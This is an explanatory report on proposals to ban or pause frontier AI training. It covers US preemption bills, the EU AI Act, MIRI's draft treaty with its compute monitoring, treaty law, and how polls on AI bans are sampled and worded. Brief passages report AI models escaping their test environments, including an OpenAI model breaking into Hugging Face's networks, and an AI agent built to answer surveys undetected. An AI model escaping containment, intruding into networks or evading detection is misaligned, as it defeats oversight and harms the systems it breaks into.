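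He is mainly concerned about laws that states have not yet written. He expects that as AI becomes more dangerous, they will pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Passing the draft could lock in a framework that soon proves too weak. A narrower clause that cancelled only the state rules the federal law replaced would meet his objection.

The three-year limit makes permanent preemption less of a concern, since states would regain their powers unless Congress renewed the clause. But the audit section would expire on the same day, so companies could demand that preemption be renewed in exchange for keeping the audits. Three years is also a long time at the current pace of AI development. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computing needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold before the states could act again. In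 June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze, including Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill.

#### The case for a single national rule

The draft's sponsors reason that AI development affects the whole country's economy and its competition with other countries, so it needs uniform federal oversight. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, argued similarly for clear, uniform standards in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave the example of some state online-safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He added that small firms suffer most from such conflicts and may withdraw from some states, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as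 States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of this is tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The age-check example is better evidence, though it concerns consumer services, which the draft mostly leaves to the states. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they can afford to comply with several sets of rules.

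The argument for national rules is stronger for a ban. A halt in one state would mostly move training elsewhere, and a catastrophe would affect other states too. Even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states deal with matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. But this is a reason for Congress to pass a national halt. The June draft would not halt training, and it would stop states from doing so.

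### Where the federal and state measures stand

The June draft never became a bill. Its sponsors replaced it with the Frontier Act, H.R. 9925, which the U.S. House of Representatives sent to its energy and science committees on 23 July. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting.

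A state ban on training falls outside all three, so it might survive the Frontier Act. Developers would argue that it still obstructs the federal scheme. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days, and final orders would expire after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. A state ban with no end date fits poorly with such short orders. Congress would have to specify whether states may go further to remove the doubt.

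Trahan now seems to favour "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that includes it, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. A developer could argue that a state halt on training replaces the federal system of audits instead of adding to it, even though a halt looks like the most protective rule possible. The current bill will lapse in January. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive, while Butler and Fiefia did not expect a comprehensive law within a year.

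Executive Order 14365 is still in force, but no state has enacted a halt on frontier training for it to target. California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois also requires audits. New York's legislature came closer to a prohibition in 2025, when it passed a version of its law that forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That provision would not have covered training, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before the law was final. State politics may change after November's elections, in which Democrats took full control of six more states.

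### What the EU AI Act allows

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, as adopted, prohibits eight uses of AI. They include manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, and reading employees' emotions at work. These bans apply whatever the size of the model, and none of them limits how large a model a company can train.

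Under the Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about the model's abilities, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model that is equally capable. Under the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, the same threshold would trigger the pause and then licensing.

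Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model from the market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

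Even a withdrawal would not amount to a ban on development. It would remove one model from one market, after officials had found a problem with the model. The company could keep the model on servers outside Europe, use it to automate its own research, and train a successor. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though a developer that wants to sell in Europe has to prepare for the rules while it trains.

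An EU member state such as France or Germany could not easily ban frontier AI development on its own. The AI Act is meant to preserve the single market, so it prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI development unless it expressly allows them. It leaves national security to the member states, but a general halt on commercial training would be hard to fit within that exception. An EU-wide ban would need a new law from the European Parliament and the national governments.

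### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted an agreement to halt the advance of AI until developers could continue safely. Aaron Scher and colleagues on its Technical Governance Team published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China impose the halt while letting people keep using today's systems.

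Members would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the House bill's threshold, and would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10^23. Training the medium model in the earlier table, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, would be illegal, while training the small one would be allowed but monitored.

To enforce these limits, members would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a monitored site. The threshold is low because a secret project could run a small cluster for a long time. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while 1,600 would need about 18 days. At $30,000 a chip, a cluster at the limit costs $480,000, so the rule would cover many universities and ordinary companies.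 Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

Inspectors would check what the registered chips were being used for, and a member that suspected a hidden site could ask for an inspection there. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better algorithms would let developers do more within any fixed compute threshold. This research is harder to monitor than chips, since a mathematician can work on an algorithm with a notebook.

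Members could respond to a violation first with sanctions, then with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against the facilities involved. They could take the same steps against a country that never joined. The threat is credible against a small state with one large data centre, but it carries a risk of nuclear war between the United States and China, so the agreement would depend on each government believing that superintelligence endangers it too. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

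### How a treaty would become US law

A treaty signed by the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 voted, the Democrats, with 56 seats, would be 11 votes short. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, although the United States had already stopped testing. A president could instead ask both chambers to approve an agreement as an ordinary law, as presidents do for most trade deals. In practice, this would take 60 votes in the Senate.

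Approving a treaty might not by itself bind AI companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that judges can't enforce a treaty as domestic law unless it was meant to take effect by itself or Congress has passed a law to carry it out. An AI treaty would need such a law to create criminal offenses, provide for inspectors and set up a chip register.

*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) seems to give Congress wide scope to pass laws that carry out a treaty. The Court let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, even if it could not otherwise have done so. *Bond v. United States* (2014) makes it risky to rely on that alone. The case concerned a chemical-weapons law passed to carry out a treaty, and the justices required a clear statement from Congress before such a law could reach local crimes. Two of them, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas,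 would have held that a treaty cannot expand Congress's powers. A law to carry out an AI treaty should therefore specify that it covers small private clusters and also rely on the commerce power.

A treaty can't override the Bill of Rights, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). In the United States, MIRI's limits on chips would raise few free-speech problems, but its limits on research would raise serious ones, especially if officials used them to stop scientists from publishing.

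### The objection that a US-only ban helps China

Opponents argue that an American ban without a treaty would hand China the lead. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. The objection assumes that Chinese laboratories would continue development, that they could catch up during the ban, and that the world would be no safer with them in the lead.

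The second assumption is plausible for a long pause. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. If creating a department and writing ordinary rules took two and a half years, Chinese companies would have more than enough time to close that gap. They would be free to continue development, though they might move more slowly without new American models to learn from.

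Access to chips could matter more than the seven months. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, citing licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. If that many chips matched those in the earlier examples and worked together, they could complete about 2.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, 270 times the House bill's threshold. Members of both parties want to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, which would make an American pause less risky.

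The sponsors answer that the United States should negotiate while the domestic pause is in force. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, and Sanders has urged Trump to seek one with Xi. Casar's point that no other industry relies on voluntary limits is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't settle what the United States should do if China refuses an agreement.

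Sanders's claim that the companies are losing control of their own technology is a better reply. If nobody can control a superintelligence, an American one is no safer than a Chinese one, and winning the race brings no advantage. But this argument persuades only people who think loss of control is likely. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to obey its makers will care a great deal about who makes it. Congress could reduce the disagreement by letting the president suspend the pause if China came close to a stated level of capability, though American companies would then have a reason to exaggerate China's progress.

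Trump and Xi discussed AI during Xi's state visit in September. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the next exchange due by November. In its statement, China called it simply an AI dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

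Neither arrangement limits training or lets inspectors into a data centre, but the incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into Chinese networks, as an OpenAI model did with Hugging Face's, US officials could tell Beijing that it was an accident, not an attack. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has asked for a further agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". That is far less than MIRI's draft, but it would require each government to let the other check something inside its laboratories, which neither has yet agreed to do.

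## How a poll on an AI ban draws its sample and states its error

The signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement wanted their prohibition to last until there was "strong public buy-in". In September 2026 Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of US voters agree with the Sanders–Casar proposal. That conclusion about well over 100 million people is based on about 1,300 responses. Its reliability depends on whose opinion the pollster set out to measure, how it found those people, and how it corrected for the people it missed.

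### Whom pollsters question and how they find them

Polls of all adults include people who never vote. Polls of registered voters leave out anyone who isn't on the electoral rolls, and polls of likely voters narrow the sample further by predicting who will turn out. ABC News, for example, makes this prediction using people's stated registration and intention to vote, their attention to the race, past voting, age and party. The choice of group can affect results on AI because likely voters tend to be older than adults in general. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for oversight of AI, found that 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35.

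Some pollsters choose adult respondents at random. Courtney Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that Pew draws home addresses from a national list and invites people by post, so nobody can sign themselves up. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a similar panel of randomly selected households, which NORC contacts by post, email, telephone and in person. Quinnipiac University's interviewers called random telephone numbers for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questions a randomly recruited online panel.

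Most people these pollsters approach never take part. Counting refusals and dropouts at every stage, the response rate was 3 per cent in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) and 6.6 per cent in a May survey by AP-NORC (2026). If people who refuse surveys think differently about AI from those who answer, random selection alone doesn't make the results representative.

The cheaper method is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer online surveys, usually for small rewards. The AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters from panels supplied by the company Cint. Data for Progress (2024), a progressive polling firm, also used a web panel to survey likely voters about AI, as did the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed adult citizens from YouGov's own opt-in panel.

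For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through a panel. The firm describes them all as "randomly selected", but a random selection of people who joined a panel isn't a random sample of the country, and the firm doesn't explain how it obtained the telephone numbers.

Every pollster then weights the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex, race and education. The AI Policy Institute also weights by 2024 presidential vote and gives less weight to people who fail attention checks. Weighting can correct for having too few young people in the sample, but it can't make up for the absence of those who never join online panels because they distrust computers.

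Pollsters usually publish the results as toplines, which give the overall percentages for each question, and crosstabs, which break them down by party, age and other groups. Crosstabs also show how many respondents are in each subgroup. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list only 55 Hispanic respondents, so any result for them would have a margin of error of at least 13 points.

### The margin of error and the design effect

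For a random sample, the usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. If a pollster drew many random samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within this distance of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is 50 per cent, where the formula simplifies to 0.98 / √n. For 1,007 respondents it gives 3.1 points. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points for a poll of that size.

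Weighting probably explains the difference. A poll that counts some people several times as much as others is less precise than one that counts everyone equally. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which they often estimate from the weights, w:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

The design effect is 1 if all the weights are equal, and the margin of error grows with its square root. A margin of 4.2 percentage points instead of 3.09 implies a design effect of (4.2 / 3.09)², or about 1.85. The poll would then be as precise as a random sample of about 545 people.

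The AI Policy Institute doesn't give a formula for its 4.2-point margin of error, but its tables suggest that the margin accounts for weighting. Hispanic respondents made up 5 per cent of the sample and 11 per cent of the weighted results, so each counted about twice on average. Weighting reduced the share of Black respondents from 18 to 11 per cent and raised the share of people who had voted in 2024 from 82 to 95 per cent. The changes by race alone would produce a design effect of about 1.09, and the change in turnout alone about 1.12. The other adjustments, including the penalty for failed attention checks, would have to account for the rest. The institute's *AIPI Survey* reports a wider margin, 4.9 points, for a slightly larger sample of 1,053 people, so the institute can't be calculating its margins from sample size alone.

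Annenberg publishes its design effect, 1.67, so its margin of error is easy to check. For its 1,320 respondents, the formula gives 3.49 points, and Annenberg reports 3.48. The table compares published margins with those that sample size alone would give.

| Pollster | Population | Recruitment | Respondents | Published margin | Margin from sample size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Adults | Random addresses | 5,119 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
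| Quinnipiac University | Adults | Random telephone numbers | 1,397 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Adults | Randomly recruited panel | 1,320 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| The Economist/YouGov | Adult citizens | Opt-in panel | 1,604 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| AI Policy Institute | Likely voters | Opt-in panels | 1,007 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Future of Life Institute | Likely voters | Web panels | 1,004 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
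| Data for Progress (2024 poll) | Likely voters | Web panel | 1,225 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Bryson Gillette | Adults | Text messages and panel | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Bryson Gillette's margin of error does not account for weighting, and Data for Progress describes its own as the margin "associated with the sample size". A published margin can therefore be smaller because the pollster left out the error that weighting adds. With the AI Policy Institute's design effect, Bryson Gillette's margin would be 3.0 points instead of 2.2.

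Even the wider margin for opt-in panels is valid only if, after weighting, people who joined the panel think like those who didn't, which nobody can fully check.

### Whether 68 per cent is really more than 64 per cent

Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress found 68 per cent support for the Sanders–Casar proposal among about 1,300 likely voters. A year earlier, Bryson Gillette had found that 64 per cent of 2,000 adults wanted superhuman AI either never developed or developed only once it was safe and controllable. To judge a gap between two polls, a reader needs the margin on the difference, which combines the errors of both:

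margin on the difference = 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,300 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 2,000) = 3.3 points

The 4-point gap between the two polls may well be due to chance. If both were simple random samples, the gap would exceed the margin of error on the difference, and a gap this large would appear only about 2 per cent of the time when support was equal. But neither was. With a design effect of 1.5, lower than Annenberg's, the margin rises to about 4.0 points, the same as the gap. Rounding adds further doubt, because the unrounded gap could be anything from 3 to 5 points.

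The margins of error also don't account for other differences between the two polls. One asked likely voters about a bill, while the other asked adults to choose among several positions on superhuman AI. In the year between the polls, AI models escaped from their test environments. Even a 10-point gap between the polls' results wouldn't show which of these differences mattered. Annenberg's method is better for detecting a change of opinion, because Annenberg repeated some questions a few months later, and 1,241 of the 1,320 respondents to the later survey had also taken the earlier one.

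### Careless and false answers in opt-in panels

Some people who join opt-in panels click through surveys for the rewards without reading the questions. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested 11,114 opt-in respondents from a marketplace run by Cint, the AI Policy Institute's supplier. He asked whether they used Fizzypress, a social network he had invented, had received money from a railway agency that closed in 1920, had served on a rare type of icebreaker, or had visited the International Space Station. Ten per cent claimed to have been to the space station, and 18 per cent said yes to at least one of the four questions.

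Many of these people say yes to almost anything, which is an extreme form of acquiescence bias (the tendency to agree with whatever a survey presents). In Mercer's test, 7 per cent of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary questions. In an earlier Pew comparison, only 1 to 2 per cent of people on randomly recruited panels did something similar. Such respondents can inflate support in a poll that describes a ban and asks for approval. If 7 per cent of the Data for Progress sample approved of everything, support among the rest would be about 66 per cent. If 18 per cent did, it would still be 61 per cent. False answers of this kind could therefore explain the whole 4-point gap between the two polls, but not the majority in favour.

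Careless respondents also tend to pick the first answer on the list. Across 13 questions, Mercer found that an answer gained an average of 7 points when it came first. The AI Policy Institute's questions on bans asked people to choose between two labelled options. The option listed first in the published questions lost by more than 40 points each time, even though it had an advantage if respondents saw the options in that order.

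Pollsters can remove some bad answers. When Mercer excluded everyone who failed his trap questions, the share of habitual yes-sayers fell to 1 per cent and the order effect fell to 3 points. Matching respondents to voter records made both problems worse, mainly because many honest people refused to give their names and addresses. Mercer notes that many standard attention checks miss bogus respondents and confuse genuine ones, so it is unclear whether the institute's practice of giving less weight to people who fail them helps much. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions and reports that the results closely matched. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the match doesn't rule out errors common to both.

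Bogus respondents distort opt-in polls most among the groups they falsely claim to belong to, especially young and Hispanic adults. In December 2023 The Economist and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. That finding was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Kennedy accepts that opt-in polls can match random-sample polls when they measure all adults' opinions on a single topic. An opt-in poll may therefore measure overall support for an AI ban well, but its estimate of support among voters under 30 is much less reliable.

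#### Answers written by AI

Mercer classed about 1 per cent of respondents' written answers as probably written by AI. He could catch only answers in an obvious AI style, and he collected them in November 2024, before AI agents became much better at completing online tasks. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that in 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that answered surveys like a human and evaded detection. It also describes an international trade in survey fraud by people, some of whom look like bots because they speak little English.

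Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think Westwood overstates the threat of AI faking survey answers. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a new analysis that found little sign of chatbots so far, though two of the researchers work for Prolific. The evidence shows that AI can fake answers, but not how often it does so in polls about AI.

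People have a financial motive to answer opt-in surveys with bots. Kennedy calculates that someone running five bot accounts could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that pay a dollar each. The same person could earn about $22 a month on Pew's panel, where each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month.

### How to check a poll that a campaign paid for

Groups that want stricter AI laws pay for many of the polls on bans. A sponsor can influence the results through the wording and order of the questions and the choice of which answers to publish, though sponsorship alone doesn't make the results false. A reader should start with the full questionnaire, because a headline such as "voters support a ban" may refer to a question about a temporary halt.

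Earlier questions can affect later answers by putting ideas in people's minds. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), respondents answer 16 questions about AI before the first one that mentions a ban. By then they have read about bioweapons, cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI, as well as critics' warnings about red tape and slower innovation. Overall, this could raise or lower support for a ban, and the institute could measure the effect by asking half the sample the ban question first.

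The institute says it tested several framings with split samples, which normally means each person sees only one version. But its crosstabs show about 1,007 answers for each of several versions of its question on safety reviews. Nearly everyone apparently answered all of them, so people may have tried to keep their answers consistent. To the institute's credit, it published the tables that let outsiders notice this.

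Questions that a sponsor leaves out are harder to spot. YouGov lets clients decide whether and how to publish the results of surveys they commission. Gaps in the question numbers can be a clue, but the pollster may have released the missing questions separately or sold them to another client. Selective publication can mislead even when every poll is sound. If a campaign ran five random polls of 1,000 people each on an evenly divided question and published only the most favourable, it would overstate support by almost 2 percentage points on average through chance alone. Choosing the most favourable of five question wordings could add much more.

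One remedy is to write the questions with an opponent. The AI Policy Institute designed a poll on California's Senate Bill 1047 with an economist who opposed the bill, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024). If both sides agree on the wording before they see the answers, neither can easily dismiss the result.

Readers also have reason to check that the poll took place. Campaigns & Elections' *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (2026) reports that a little-known firm called Median Strategies admitted in 2026 that it had invented surveys in Wisconsin and Los Angeles. Some researchers blamed the news outlets and poll trackers that had passed on the results without vetting them. A journalist can verify details such as a named panel supplier and full tables, though these don't prove that a poll is genuine.

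## What polls find when they ask for or against a ban

An approve-or-oppose question describes one policy and asks whether the respondent supports it. Polls of this kind often find that 60 to 70 per cent of Americans support some restriction on building very powerful AI, and campaigners tend to cite the results together. But the pollsters asked about at least four different policies: a pause, a ban until developers prove the technology safe, a permanent ban, and strict regulation. Someone who wants a six-month pause may oppose a permanent ban, and someone who wants strict regulation may oppose both the pause and the ban.

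### The main results

Data for Progress published its poll on the Sanders–Casar proposal on 9 September 2026, six days after the sponsors announced it. According to Common Dreams, 68 per cent of likely voters supported the proposal and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 per cent among Republicans. Common Dreams summarises the question without giving its exact wording. Respondents apparently gave a single answer covering both a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent prohibition on superintelligence.

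The Bryson Gillette poll for the Future of Life Institute ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and produced two easily confused results of 64 per cent. In the institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The other 64 per cent combines people who said companies should "never" develop superhuman AI with people who said companies should wait until it was safe and controllable.

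In Bryson Gillette's full report, 30 per cent of respondents answered "never", so about 34 per cent wanted to wait. Another 16 per cent gave answers the firm classes as ambiguous, and 16 per cent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Respondents were less wary of "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals. Seventeen per cent wanted companies never to develop it, and 40 per cent wanted them to wait until it was safe.

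Pollsters found similar majorities in 2023, before the incidents of summer 2026. YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute that September, and 63 per cent of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* The Sentience Institute surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July that year. In its *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, 63 per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 64 per cent supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train it.

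YouGov had also asked about a six-month pause in April 2023, soon after the open letter that called for one. The Sentience Institute later repeated YouGov's question, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a modified version.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked respondents to choose among four speeds of AI development. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30 per cent wanted a pause until someone could assess the safety of powerful AI, 47 per cent wanted to slow down to allow that assessment, 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent wanted to go faster.

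British results look similar. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. Time magazine reported that 60 per cent supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent supported a law making developers prove their systems safe before release. Like most of the American polls, this one had a sponsor that wanted stricter rules. It also doesn't measure public opinion in China, whose government would have to agree to any effective treaty.

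| Policy | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | YouGov, April 2023 (six months) | 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
| Pause | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 51% for, 25% against, 20% neutral, 4% don't know |
| Pause | Sentience Institute, 2023 (six months) | 69% for |
| Pause | Future of Life Institute, 2025 (until proven safe) | 64% for |
| Pause | Quinnipiac, September 2026 (until safety can be assessed) | 30% chose it, 66% chose another speed |
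| Ban until proven safe | Bryson Gillette, 2025 (superhuman AI) | About 34% chose it |
| Permanent ban | Bryson Gillette, 2025 (superhuman AI) | 30% chose it |
| Permanent ban | Sentience Institute, 2023 (AI smarter than humans) | 63% for, among people with an opinion |
| Permanent ban | YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, 2025 (AI smarter than humans) | 60% for |
| Preventing superintelligence | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023 | 63% for |
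| Pause and permanent ban in one question | Data for Progress, September 2026 | 68% for, 25% against |
| Strict regulation | Rethink Priorities, 2023 (a federal agency like the one for medicines) | 70% for, 21% against, 9% don't know |
| Strict regulation | Future of Life Institute, 2025 (slow, heavily regulated development) | 73% for, 12% against |
| Strict regulation | Quinnipiac, September 2026 (independent safety standards) | 86% for |

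Strict regulation usually gets the most support. Support for a permanent ban ranges from 30 to 63 per cent, and much of that variation is probably due to the answers each poll offered. Bryson Gillette let respondents choose to wait for proof of safety, while the Sentience Institute only let them agree or disagree with a ban, so many who would eventually lift a ban probably agreed. The AI Policy Institute's 63 per cent has its own row because respondents were endorsing an aim of regulation, which they could do without wanting a criminal law to achieve it.

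Polls can also seem to conflict because they ask about different technologies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. This is compatible with the Data for Progress result of the week before, because someone can want to keep using a chatbot at work and still support a ban on superintelligence.

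### How wording moves the answer

Data for Progress asked about two policies in one question, so a voter who likes the Sanders–Casar pause but thinks a permanent ban on superintelligence goes too far had to accept or reject both. If she said yes, she was counted as supporting a ban she opposes. The 68 per cent therefore measures support for the package, which is useful for predicting reactions to the bill but doesn't show how many people want superintelligence banned for good.

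A reassuring condition also raises support. Few people want to say that a company should build something before anyone knows it is safe, so "until proven safe" makes opposition sound reckless. The phrase also unites people with opposite expectations, since some may think the proof will take a year and others may think it will never come, which would make the ban permanent. The Sanders–Casar pause would end once a regulator had issued rules, a much easier condition to meet, so the institute's 64 per cent is only indirect evidence of support for that pause.

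Campaigners can overstate a poll result when they summarise it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, claims in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. For superhuman AI, that group includes roughly 11 per cent who would let companies proceed through normal business processes, as well as everyone who was ambivalent or unsure.

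#### Unfamiliar terms

Many respondents have to guess what "superintelligence" means. The Sentience Institute asked people when "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" would arrive without defining either term, because it wanted to record people's own understanding. The median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years and superintelligence in five.

In the same survey, 71 per cent supported a global ban on "AI-enhanced humans" and 72 per cent supported one on "robot-human hybrids". Both bans had more support than a ban on AI smarter than humans. Taken strictly, either term could include someone with an AI-powered hearing aid. The institute presumes that people had something more futuristic in mind, and warns that the answers may reflect a general fear of advanced AI. Some of the support for banning AI smarter than humans may come from the same fear.

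Describing AI in a poll question can help respondents, but it can also push them towards an answer. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that only 9 per cent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48 per cent did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's phrase made people think of hostile machines, but its own poll also offered a wider range of answers, so the description may explain only part of the gap.

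Bryson Gillette's descriptions were longer and more even-handed. Respondents read that superhuman AI could make discoveries that human researchers could not and "outmaneuver human organizations", that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics feared extreme risks. They then rated reasons for and against developing it. Some respondents seem to have struggled with this format, since 23 per cent called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others probably lost track of the negatives in the wording.

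#### Agreeing with whatever the survey presents

The Sentience Institute's survey includes a direct check for acquiescence bias. When asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71 per cent of people with an opinion said they did. When asked whether they opposed the same regulation, 37 per cent said they did. If everyone had answered consistently, the two figures would add up to no more than 100 per cent. They add up to 108, so about 8 per cent agreed with both versions, or would have if they had seen both.

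A reader who saw only the supportive version might conclude that the public favoured such regulation by 71 to 29 per cent. Excluding the 8 per cent who agreed with both versions leaves 63 per cent in favour and 29 per cent against. That is still a majority, but the same correction could reduce 55 per cent support for a ban to less than half.

Bryson Gillette's poll may show the same problem. Among respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, but 39 per cent also supported unrestricted development. These respondents may have agreed with each proposal separately instead of comparing them.

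#### Who counts, and what came before

Pollsters also differ in how they treat people without an opinion. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) explains that the Sentience Institute excludes these people from its agreement figures but includes them in its figure for the six-month pause. In the same survey, 19 per cent were unsure whether AI was developing too fast. If as many had no opinion on banning AI smarter than humans, the 63 per cent in favour would be 51 per cent of all respondents.

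The other questions in a survey may matter just as much. In 2023 the same team asked about a ban on sentient AI (AI that can have experiences such as pain) in two surveys. Support was 62 per cent in the main survey, which focuses on how people should treat AI, and 70 per cent in the supplement, which focuses on risk and safety. The difference is consistent with questions about danger making a ban more attractive, though it may partly come from who took each survey or from small changes in wording.

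### Rethink Priorities' test of the pause question

YouGov tried three versions of its pause question in April 2023. Between 58 and 61 per cent supported a pause, depending on the version, and 19 to 23 per cent opposed it. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Mentioning such an endorsement can lead people to agree because experts do, or because they think the pollster wants them to.

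To reduce this pressure, Rethink Priorities changed the wording to say that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added a short statement of the opposing view from other technology leaders. In its poll, 51 per cent supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it, 20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent didn't know. Support was 7 to 10 points lower than in YouGov's polls but still twice the opposition. Rethink Priorities concluded that support for a pause was robust, and suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

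Wording may not be the main reason the polls differ. One of YouGov's versions included a brief opposing argument, and 60 per cent of people still supported a pause while 21 per cent opposed it, about the same as in the other two versions. Rethink Priorities also recorded neutral answers, which may have drawn some people away from support, but that can't explain the whole difference. Among people who took a side, 67 per cent supported the pause in its poll, compared with 74 per cent in the YouGov version with the opposing argument.

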